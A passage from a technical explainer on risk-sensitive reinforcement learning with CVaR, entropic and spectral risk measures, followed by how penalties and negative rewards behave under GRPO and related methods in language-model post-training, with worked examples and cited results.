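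When the target is fixed, the policy affects only the average shortfall, and ordinary reinforcement learning can minimise an average. A program can therefore alternate between improving the policy for the current target and resetting the target to the new policy's value-at-risk (VaR).

This alternation can get stuck. Suppose the learner always takes the risky action, so the target is 10. The safe action always falls 7 short, while the risky action falls 5.5 short on average, so the learner stays with the risky action and a CVaR of −45. With a target of 3, the safe action would have no shortfall and the risky action would average 5.15, so the learner would switch to the safe action. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, use a scheme of this kind and prove that no round lowers the objective, but the scheme can still settle on a poor solution.

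### The CVaR policy gradient, step by step

Policy gradients are the most popular way to optimise CVaR. One round of training works as follows.

1. The learner runs its policy for $N$ episodes and records each total return $R_i$.
2. The algorithm sorts the returns and takes the one at position $\alpha N$ from the bottom as its estimate $\hat q$ of the VaR.
3. It discards every episode with a return above $\hat q$ and gives each of the others the weight $R_i - \hat q$, which is zero or negative.
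4. It moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode fell below $\hat q$.

Suppose the learner in the example takes each action half the time, with $\alpha$ at 5% and 100 episodes per batch. A typical batch contains two failures, so the five worst episodes are those two and three safe episodes with a return of 3, which makes $\hat q$ equal to 3. Each failure gets a weight of −103 and the safe episodes get zero, so the whole update comes from two of the 100 episodes.

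About 8% of batches contain no failures. The five worst returns are then all 3, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. About 11% of batches contain five or more failures, which makes $\hat q$ equal to −100. Every weight is zero again, so the batches with the most failures don't change the policy either.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse two faults of this method. It uses only a fraction $\alpha$ of its data, so at $\alpha = 5\%$ it needs roughly 20 times as many episodes as a risk-neutral method. It also never learns from good episodes, which they call "blindness to success".

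Their example is a maze where the learner earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard stands on the short path and takes an average of 32 points from the learner. This lowers the short path's average return by 6.4 points, which still leaves it above that of a longer, unguarded path, but the longer path has the higher CVaR. Early in training, the worst 5% of episodes are those where the learner met the guard or never reached the target. If the learner happens to reach the target by the long path, its return is too high for that episode to be among the worst 5% used for training.

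The update can also be zero, as it was in the batches with many failures. Early in training, about 90% of episodes in the maze reached neither the guard nor the target, so their returns were identical. When more than a fraction $\alpha$ of returns are tied for the lowest, every weight is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that training with large batches is unlikely to escape these zero updates by chance. With 400 episodes per update, $\alpha$ at 5% and a quarter of returns tied, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

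To fix this, they start with $\alpha$ at 100% and lower it gradually, so the learner finds successful behaviour before it concentrates on the tail. They also make the simulator produce difficult conditions, such as the presence of a guard, more often, and reweight the results to correct for this. In the maze, the learner found the long path. In a simulated car-following task, it kept a safe margin in an episode where the risk-neutral policy crashed and the standard CVaR policy stayed needlessly far back. The sampling method works only when the designer can control the conditions.

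### Repairs that use more of the data

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that many tasks call for caution in only a few places. Their policy mixes two others:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi_n(a \mid s)$$

The mixture's risk-neutral part $\pi_n$ learns from every episode, while the CVaR gradient trains the adjustable part $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$. In a variant of the maze, the risk-averse policy differed from the risk-neutral one mainly near the starting square. On two simulated robots, the mixture learned to move away from a region with noisy rewards, while the standard CVaR gradient left the robots close to their starting positions. The mixture suits only tasks where the risk-averse and risk-neutral policies are mostly the same.

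*Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) uses every episode but weights each reward by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail. Two episodes that are identical up to step 20 therefore get the same weights up to that point, even if one ends badly.

Kim and Min tested this on a version of blackjack in which the player draws random numbers between 0 and 4 and loses about 30 for exceeding 21. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the best policy tends to stop at about 14. Near that policy, the variance of their gradient estimate was 6.7, compared with 24.7 for the standard method. They also ran a backtest that traded the difference between two stocks. Their method earned the highest cumulative return, but its objective gave CVaR a small weight alongside the average, and cumulative return is a poor measure of performance on the worst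 days.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient that raises the individual quantiles below $\alpha$. CVaR is the average of those quantiles, so the goal stays the same. Unlike whole-episode CVaR, a quantile has its own Bellman equation. This lets a critic evaluate actions one step at a time in every episode, so good episodes also contribute to the update. For the quantile at level $u$, an action scores $u$ if the estimated return after it is above the current estimate, and $-(1-u)$ if it is below.

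They compared these methods on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The maze has one square with very noisy rewards. In the lunar lander task, landing on the right adds noise that averages zero, and drifting to one side does the same in the pendulum task. *Return capping*, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues, stops counting reward above an estimated VaR.

| Method | Maze | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
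| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CVaR gradient | Failed | Slow to learn | Cautious but slow |
| Predicted tail weights | Improved, then failed | Failed | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | High return, cautious in some runs | High return, not reliably cautious | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than standard | Faster than standard |
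| Quantile gradient | Cautious in all runs | Landed left almost every time | High return and cautious |

Every method used only 20 episodes per policy update, so the standard method had just two to four useful episodes each time. The methods from Kim and Min and from Mead and colleagues might do better with larger batches or tuning for these tasks. Luo and Delage haven't proved that their quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

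### Judging the whole episode or each step

All these methods optimize *static* CVaR, which measures the tail of the whole episode's return. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) identifies the main drawback of static CVaR as *time inconsistency*, meaning the ranking of two actions can change during the episode.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%. In nine episodes out of ten, the return is 0. In the tenth, the learner loses 200 and then chooses between the safe and risky actions. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes is exactly the episodes with this loss, so the CVaR is −200 plus the average result of the choice. That is −197 for the safe action and −195.5 for the risky one, so the best plan is to take the risk. After the loss, the CVaR of the remaining return is 3 for the safe action and −45 for the risky one, so the learner now prefers the safe action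 even though it had planned to take the risk in this situation.

A designer may not want a robot that gambles after an accident. Moghimi and Ku describe the opposite effect after good luck, when the agent becomes more cautious because only very bad later results could put the episode in the tail.

*Dynamic* CVaR avoids the reversal by applying the risk measure at every step. With $\rho$ as the risk measure, the objective is

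$$\rho\bigl(R_0 + \gamma\,\rho(R_1 + \gamma\,\rho(R_2 + \cdots))\bigr)$$

In the two-step example, the learner plans to take the safe action and then takes it. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) explains that dynamic risk measures are time-consistent and have Bellman equations, but static ones are often easier to interpret.

Dynamic CVaR is consistent, but its pessimism builds up over an episode. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 1. In the worst tenth of episodes, the learner loses about 2.8 on average. Dynamic CVaR at 10% treats every step as a loss and values the episode at −10, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion.

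A common shortcut with a distributional critic is to pick the action with the highest CVaR of the return still to come. In the two-step example, this rule picks the safe action, as dynamic CVaR would. But if the learner can give up 5 units of reward to avoid the ten small gambles, the rule picks the gambles because their CVaR of −2.8 is better than −5. Static CVaR would also pick the gambles, while dynamic CVaR would avoid them. The shortcut can therefore follow different objectives in different states, and Lim and Malik show in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that it can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR. Luo and colleagues found that it failed to learn a reasonable lunar-lander policy at $\alpha = 0.1$.

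### Keeping track of the reward so far

Optimising static CVaR generally requires a policy that takes into account the reward accumulated so far in the episode, so Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011 adding this total, $k$, to the usual state. For a fixed target $y$, the learner receives a training reward only at the end of the episode. This reward is $-(y-k)^+$, which penalises any shortfall below the target.

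In the two-step example with a target of 0, a learner that has lost 200 will miss the target whatever it does, so it minimises the shortfall by choosing the action with the higher average, which is the risky one. If it had lost nothing, the safe action would have no shortfall and the risky action would have an average shortfall of 5. A policy that doesn't take $k$ as an input has to act the same way in both cases. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR use only such policies.

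A single reward at the end of a long episode makes learning slow. Return capping spreads the reward out by giving the change in $\min(k, y)$ at each step, but setting $y$ requires a good estimate of the best policy's VaR. Lim and Malik combined the running total with a distributional critic. Luo and colleagues note that the behaviour of this rule is poorly understood when the policy isn't already optimal, and it also failed in their lunar-lander test.

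### Entropic and spectral risk

The *entropic risk measure* replaces the sharp cut-off at $\alpha$ with an exponential weighting:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[Z] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(Z)$$

Negative values of $\beta$ penalise risk, and the approximation holds when $\beta$ is close to zero. In the safe-or-risky example, the safe action has the higher value once $\beta$ is below about −0.0045. At $\beta = -0.1$, the risky action's value is about −70.

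Without discounting, entropic risk is time-consistent, because an earlier loss adds the same constant to every option. It also has a simple Bellman equation:

$$Q_\beta(s,a) = r + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Q_\beta(s',a')}\right]$$

The exponential can overflow or underflow. With $\beta = -1$, a return of −100 becomes $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks often use. A return of 110 becomes $e^{-110}$, which rounds to zero. The right $\beta$ also depends on the reward scale. Dividing all rewards by 100 requires multiplying $\beta$ by 100 to keep the same preferences, whereas the $\alpha$ in CVaR needs no adjustment.

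In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) demonstrated the problem on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. When the critic learned $e^{\beta Q}$ directly, its values and gradients were near zero for negative $\beta$ and very large for positive $\beta$. Training produced a good policy for only one of four choices of $\beta$ between −1 and 1. Their version, which learns the logarithm instead and then rescales and clips the gradients, succeeded with all four. It also outperformed an earlier entropic method on each of three simulated robot tasks with noisy regions. They warn that their fixes may not work in every setting and that $\beta$ still needs tuning for each task.

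*Spectral risk measures* generalise CVaR by giving every quantile its own weight:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ integrate to 1 and never increase as outcomes get better. CVaR sets $\phi(u)$ to $1/\alpha$ for $u$ up to $\alpha$ and to zero above it. A smoother choice is $\phi(u) = c\,e^{-cu}/(1-e^{-c})$, where a larger $c$ means more caution. Unlike entropic risk, this applies the exponential to an outcome's rank instead of its value, so large returns can't make the exponential overflow.

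Mean-CVaR, another spectral measure, gives weight $\omega$ to the ordinary average and the rest to CVaR. It reduces blindness to success because good episodes still count. But the weights can be misleading. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the safe action in the example scores higher unless $\omega$ is at least 97%.

### Results from recorded data and robots

*Offline* learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, which avoids dangerous exploration. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC for this setting. An imitation network proposes actions like those in the recordings, and a second network adjusts them to raise the CVaR estimated by the critic. O-RAAC uses the step-by-step shortcut, so Lim and Malik's objection applies to it.

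In a preliminary test without recordings, a simulated car had to reach a goal quickly. Each step carried a penalty of 10, and each step above the speed limit had a 20% chance of a further penalty of 25. The risk-neutral car sped on 13 of its 24 steps, with an average return of 80 and a CVaR of 16 at the 10% level. The risk-averse car never sped and took 33 steps, with an average return and CVaR of 48.

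Armengol Urpí and colleagues used recordings of three simulated robots and added random penalties for high speed or excessive tilt. On a two-legged walker with recordings from a moderately skilled policy, O-RAAC's CVaR was 751, compared with 517 for the best risk-neutral method, though the two methods had similar averages. On the simulated cheetah, training with $\alpha$ at 25% gave a better average over the worst 10% than training at 10%, perhaps because the milder objective depends less on the critic's noisiest quantiles.

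Moghimi and Ku tested their whole-episode method on the same robots, with similar penalties. The table compares it with the risk-neutral algorithms it extends, TD3 for online training and TD3BC for training on recordings. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task | Average, risk-neutral | Average, Mean-CVaR | Worst 20%, risk-neutral | Worst 20%, Mean-CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
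| Cheetah, online | 82 | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Hopper, online | 100 | 101 | 95 | 99 |
| Walker, online | 82 | 97 | 67 | 94 |
| Cheetah, recordings | 53 | 53 | 43 | 39 |
| Hopper, recordings | 68 | 54 | 57 | 43 |
| Walker, recordings | 86 | 89 | 70 | 82 |

When training used recordings, risk aversion lowered the tail score on two of the three robots, and on the hopper it lowered the average too. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles caused this. The online gains also need careful interpretation. A fully trained risk-neutral learner should have the highest average, but its average was lower on the cheetah and walker, which suggests that the two algorithms also differed in how well they learned.

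The finance test used 20 years of prices for US shares and gold, with the last fifth held back. On the held-back period, training on CVaR alone raised the worst-20% score from 1 to 33 but lowered the average from 100 to 87. The worst-20% score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41, and the largest fall in portfolio value was about 24% under both training methods. In an HIV treatment simulator, using recorded data, Mean-CVaR raised the score over the worst tenth of episodes from 37 to 44.

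All of these results come from simulators or historical prices. Bodnar and colleagues (2020) tried risk measures on physical robot arms that grasp objects, and Schneider and colleagues (2024) tried them on the four-legged robot ANYmal. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* lists both among the methods that apply CVaR step by step, so success on hardware wouldn't show that they optimise the tail of the whole episode's return. A working prototype is also weaker evidence than a record of failures in routine use.

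### Would a larger penalty do the same job?

For a single choice like the safe-or-risky example, it would. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or fails with a return of −100, and the failure probability $p$ is below $\alpha$. Its CVaR is $10 - 110p/\alpha$, while its ordinary average with a penalty of $P$ is $10 - p(10+P)$. The two are equal when

$$P = \frac{110}{\alpha} - 10$$

At a level of 10%, CVaR is therefore equivalent to raising the penalty from 100 to 1,090. The designer still has to choose a penalty, because CVaR is calculated from the original 100. If failure gave 0 instead, the risky action's CVaR at 10% would be 5, and the learner would still take the risk.

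The published benchmarks don't settle whether training with conditional value-at-risk works better than raising the penalty, because their designers added the hazards and knew where they were. In the speeding-car test, the fast policy's average was 32 points higher than the slow policy's over 13 risky steps. Raising the penalty from 25 to about 37 would have made the averages equal, and a larger penalty would have favoured the slow car. Armengol Urpí and colleagues don't list a risk-neutral learner with a larger penalty among their baselines.

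CVaR has a clearer advantage when the designer doesn't know the source of the risk. The noise in the lunar lander task averages zero, so a risk-neutral learner would have no reason to avoid it even if it were ten times larger. A designer could penalise landing on the right, but only after discovering the noise. CVaR also covers episodes that go badly through many small losses, where no single event deserves a large penalty. It suits investment because a bad quarter can have many causes and investors already measure risk by the worst outcomes.

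CVaR is less useful for a catastrophe whose probability is far below $\alpha$. With one failure in 10,000 episodes and $\alpha$ at 5%, only one tail episode in 500 is a failure, so most updates would improve the policy's behavior in ordinary poor episodes. Lowering $\alpha$ to match the failure rate would leave almost no episodes to learn from. A designer who can identify the catastrophe should start with a penalty or a cost limit and make the catastrophe more frequent in the simulator. A CVaR method should have to outperform a baseline risk-neutral learner trained with several penalty sizes.

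## Negative rewards in language-model post-training

In language-model training, raising a penalty to make the model more careful often has no effect, because a popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) rescales the rewards for each prompt before using them.

A language model first learns to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of one), and an episode is one answer to a prompt. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete.

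### Where the rewards come from

For open-ended requests, the reward often comes from a *preference model*. This network learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, and its training uses only the difference between the two scores $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 predict that the first answer wins 73% of the time, and so do scores of −7 and −8. The zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so a negative score doesn't mean an answer was bad.

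Many recipes also charge the model for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the charge is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the *KL divergence* from the original model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites 0.04 as a common value of $\beta$ when an automatic checker supplies the reward. At that value, an answer that training has made 20 times as likely receives a penalty of 0.12. An answer that has become less likely receives a small bonus instead.

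Developers disagree about whether they need this penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, describes leaving it out without destabilising training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's reward eventually crashed without it. *Ring-Zero* used algorithms that strongly amplify unlikely tokens, which it found faster but less stable, so each result may be right for its own training recipe.

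Automatic checkers are the main source of reward for mathematics and programming. Olmo 3's mathematics checker gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, the team tried both the share of tests passed and a strict 1 or 0 as the reward. Other recipes use negative rewards. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, plus 1 for following the required format or −1 for breaking it.

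*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a reward with a length deduction usually has the form $R_{\text{acc}} - \alpha f(\text{length})$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the deduction and $f$ measures length relative to the other answers in the group. Ding's *Reward Loop* lists a ready-made penalty for overlong answers in the training library verl. A developer can instead ignore answers that hit the length limit, since the reasoning in a cut-off answer may have been correct so far. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach, but the Olmo 3 team tried filtering out overlong answers and saw no consistent improvement.

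### How GRPO cancels the size of a penalty

GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose $k$ of the answers fail, and a failure scores $d$ less than a success. The mean is then $dk/G$ below the reward for success, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The gap $d$ appears in both, so it cancels:

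$$A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With one failure in a group of eight, the failure gets −2.65 and each success gets 0.38. Scores of 1 and 0 produce exactly these advantages, and so do scores of 1 and −1 or 1 and −1,000. (Programs that compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ get −2.47 and 0.35.)

| Wrong answers out of 8 | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of each right answer |
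| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The penalty for a wrong answer depends only on how rare wrong answers are within the group, so the reward value the designer assigns to a wrong answer has no effect. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the group mean.

If answers can only be right or wrong, losing the size of the penalty does little harm, since the best policy is to be right as often as possible whatever the penalty. It matters more when there is a third outcome, as in the safe-or-risky example. Suppose each group contains four safe and four risky attempts. At a 5% failure rate, no risky attempt fails in 81% of groups, so each risky attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each safe one −1. If one fails and the penalty is enormous, the failure gets −2.65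 and every other attempt gets 0.38, so the four risky attempts total −1.51. Averaged over all groups, a risky attempt has an advantage of about +0.74. The learner therefore moves towards the risky action even if the penalty is a million, far above the break-even penalty of 130.

The same division can also greatly magnify a small deduction. Suppose all eight answers are correct and one loses 0.01 for being too long. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong answer. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the same deduction would change the long answer's advantage by only about 0.02. A weak length penalty therefore has a large effect on easy prompts, where nothing else distinguishes the answers, and a format penalty does the same on prompts the model always gets wrong.

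### Dropping the division

In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Olmo 3 and Mellum2 adopted this change. Mellum2 compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others. If successes score 1 and failures score 0, a lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −1 and each success gets 0.14. Scores of 1 and −9 would make those advantages ten times larger. In the safe-or-risky example, the average update would again favour the safe action once the penalty passes 130.

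Some methods still divide by the standard deviation. DAPO, another widely used variant, does so for each prompt but drops the reference-model penalty, as the formulas in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) show. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a recipe for models that use tools, also divides by each prompt's standard deviation. *Architecture-Aware Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This preserves the differences between prompts, but a negative reward large enough to dominate the batch still inflates the standard deviation it is divided by, as happened with the robots' reward normalisers.

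Olmo 3's stated reason for dropping division by the standard deviation is that it biases training towards prompts that are very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, in large groups, an improvement on a prompt the model solves with probability $p$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at 50% and about 10 at 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on prompts the model almost always solves or almost always fails, but this exaggerates the effect in small groups. In a group of eight, division multiplies the advantages by 3 if the split is 7–1 and by 2 if it is even. The absolute values of the advantages still add up to more in the even group, 8 against 5.3.

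How much the choice matters in practice depends on the rewards:

- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO and 52.6% with the standard formula, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.
- On a number puzzle called Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports average accuracy of 85% without division and 60% with it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model the figures were 84% and 86%.
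- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks, found that removing the division improved stability when nearly all the rewards were the same, as on easy data, and otherwise made little difference.

Graded rewards give a clearer reason not to divide by the group's standard deviation. This division assigns the same advantages to a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 as to one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the answers in the second group differ little in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes this point and reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward with a fixed scaling factor.

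However, without the division, a model can fail to learn from a weak reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Under GRPO, the model produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, it did so 0% of the time over five runs, even though tool-calling accuracy barely changed. GDPO's own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, reached 81%. Separate normalisation discards the rewards' original scales, so the designer has to set their relative importance afterwards.

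GRPO has another bias that weakens penalties. The original formula averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −2.65 therefore gets −0.00265 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but −0.000265 if it has 10,000. *What Broke & Why* points out that this favours long wrong answers. It also favours short correct ones, since they receive more reinforcement per token. Olmo 3 and Mellum2 instead divide by the total number of tokens across all the answers, so each token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty regardless of the answer's length.

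### Training only on right answers or only on wrong ones

GRPO subtracts the mean reward, so right answers get positive advantages even when they score 0 and wrong ones score −1. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the positive and negative signals by updating the model on only correct or only incorrect answers, without subtracting a mean. Correct answers had a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1.

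Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, was trained on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The tests measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. AIME 2025 is a harder mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
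| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never received a reward for a correct answer did almost as well on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO. It also matched the untrained model's success rate over 256 attempts, while training on correct answers alone lowered that rate by almost six percentage points on MATH. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less informative because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

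Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at one token at a time. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it samples the first. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the update lowers the first token's score in proportion to $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and raises the other two in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06. Each alternative's score therefore rises in proportion to its existing probability. If the answer is right, the update raises the first token's score and lowers those of all the alternatives, including other correct ones. Many such updates narrow the range of answers the model gives.

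A penalty thus moves probability towards the model's next-best guesses, which helps only if those guesses are good. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on three models and compared the results with DAPO, which learns from both correct and incorrect answers. On the mathematics-specialised Qwen model, training on either kind of answer alone improved the training reward, though less than training on both. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, training on either kind alone made the reward worse.

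The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had received only general pretraining. When it trained on incorrect answers alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and it eventually produced garbled text, because the updates kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. Training on correct answers alone led it to guess the final answer instead of reasoning step by step.

Tang and colleagues also trained the specialised Qwen model on both correct and wrong answers while scaling the advantages of one kind by factors from 0.2 to 5. The ratio between the two weights affected training much more than their absolute sizes. Increasing the relative weight of correct answers raised the training reward faster but reduced variety. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on the validation problems. Zhu and colleagues got their best results with a tenth of the weight,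 but they applied it to raw rewards, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Both studies support giving wrong answers more weight on this one model family, and Tang and colleagues' other results are a reason to keep some positive signal.

Separate weights for good and bad examples go back at least to KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. KTO trains on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. It is named after the psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but it doesn't require a heavier weight on bad examples. Developers could use the two weights just to balance a dataset that contained many more examples of one kind.

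### All-wrong groups and old answers

Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with groups of 16 answers per prompt. Early in training, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong, and about 35% still were at the end.

Olmo 3 and DAPO discard groups with identical rewards and sample new prompts to fill the batch. This keeps the batch size steady, but the model learns nothing from the discarded answers. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) takes a cruder approach and gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes all of those answers less likely, with no indication of which was closest to correct.

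Feng and colleagues penalise a wrong answer more if the model was more confident in it. They measure confidence by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower it. In a group of 16 wrong answers, the most confident answer gets a reward of −1/16, and an answer with half its confidence gets −1/48. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and multiplies the result by 0.25, so all-wrong groups count for less than groups that contain a correct answer.

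In mixed groups, their method also adjusts the rewards of wrong answers by confidence. Over two runs, Pass@1 on MATH rose from 54.1% with GRPO to 56.6% for the Llama model, and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B. Pass@16 rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. As a side effect, training makes some wrong answers more likely, because the least confident answers in an all-wrong group have positive advantages once the algorithm subtracts the mean. This encourages the model to try different answers, but the reward provides no evidence that they are better.

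Negative signals are riskier when the answers come from an older version of the model. Feng and colleagues cite Arnal and colleagues (2025), who found that giving negative examples less weight can help in this situation. A penalty on fresh answers fades as the model stops making the mistake, but a stored mistake stays in the data, and each pass lowers its probability further. The lost probability goes to other answers that nobody has checked.

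PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, only partly solves this problem. It stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen far enough since the answer was sampled. But if the token has instead become five times as likely, its penalty counts five times as much. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) shows that a few wrong answers containing such tokens can dominate the update for a whole group.

### Penalties for confident errors

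Scores of 1 and 0 encourage guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. The classical remedy is to give 0 for abstaining and to subtract $c$ for a wrong answer. The earlier break-even formula applies, with abstaining as the safe action. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the designer sets

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 9 for a threshold of 0.9, and 99 for a threshold of 0.99. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of scoring, with the penalty stated in the prompt, to reduce *hallucinations*, which are confident but false statements.

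The rule describes a perfectly rational agent, which training may not produce. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches. One version rewarded only correct answers. Another used scores of 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to a threshold of 0.5. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
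| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, 1 for correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, 1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen, 1 for correct, otherwise 0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen, 1 / 0 / −1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

The penalty greatly reduced errors, but both models also gave fewer correct answers than before training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "abstention trap" early in training. Many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, after which all the rewards were equal and learning stopped.

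In KARL, the reward for abstaining depends on the answers in the group. If at least one is correct, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, it scores 1. In the first stage, half the questions use the plain 1-or-0 reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns when not to. Using the plain reward for all the first-stage questions failed because the model stopped abstaining, which left the second stage no abstentions to reward.

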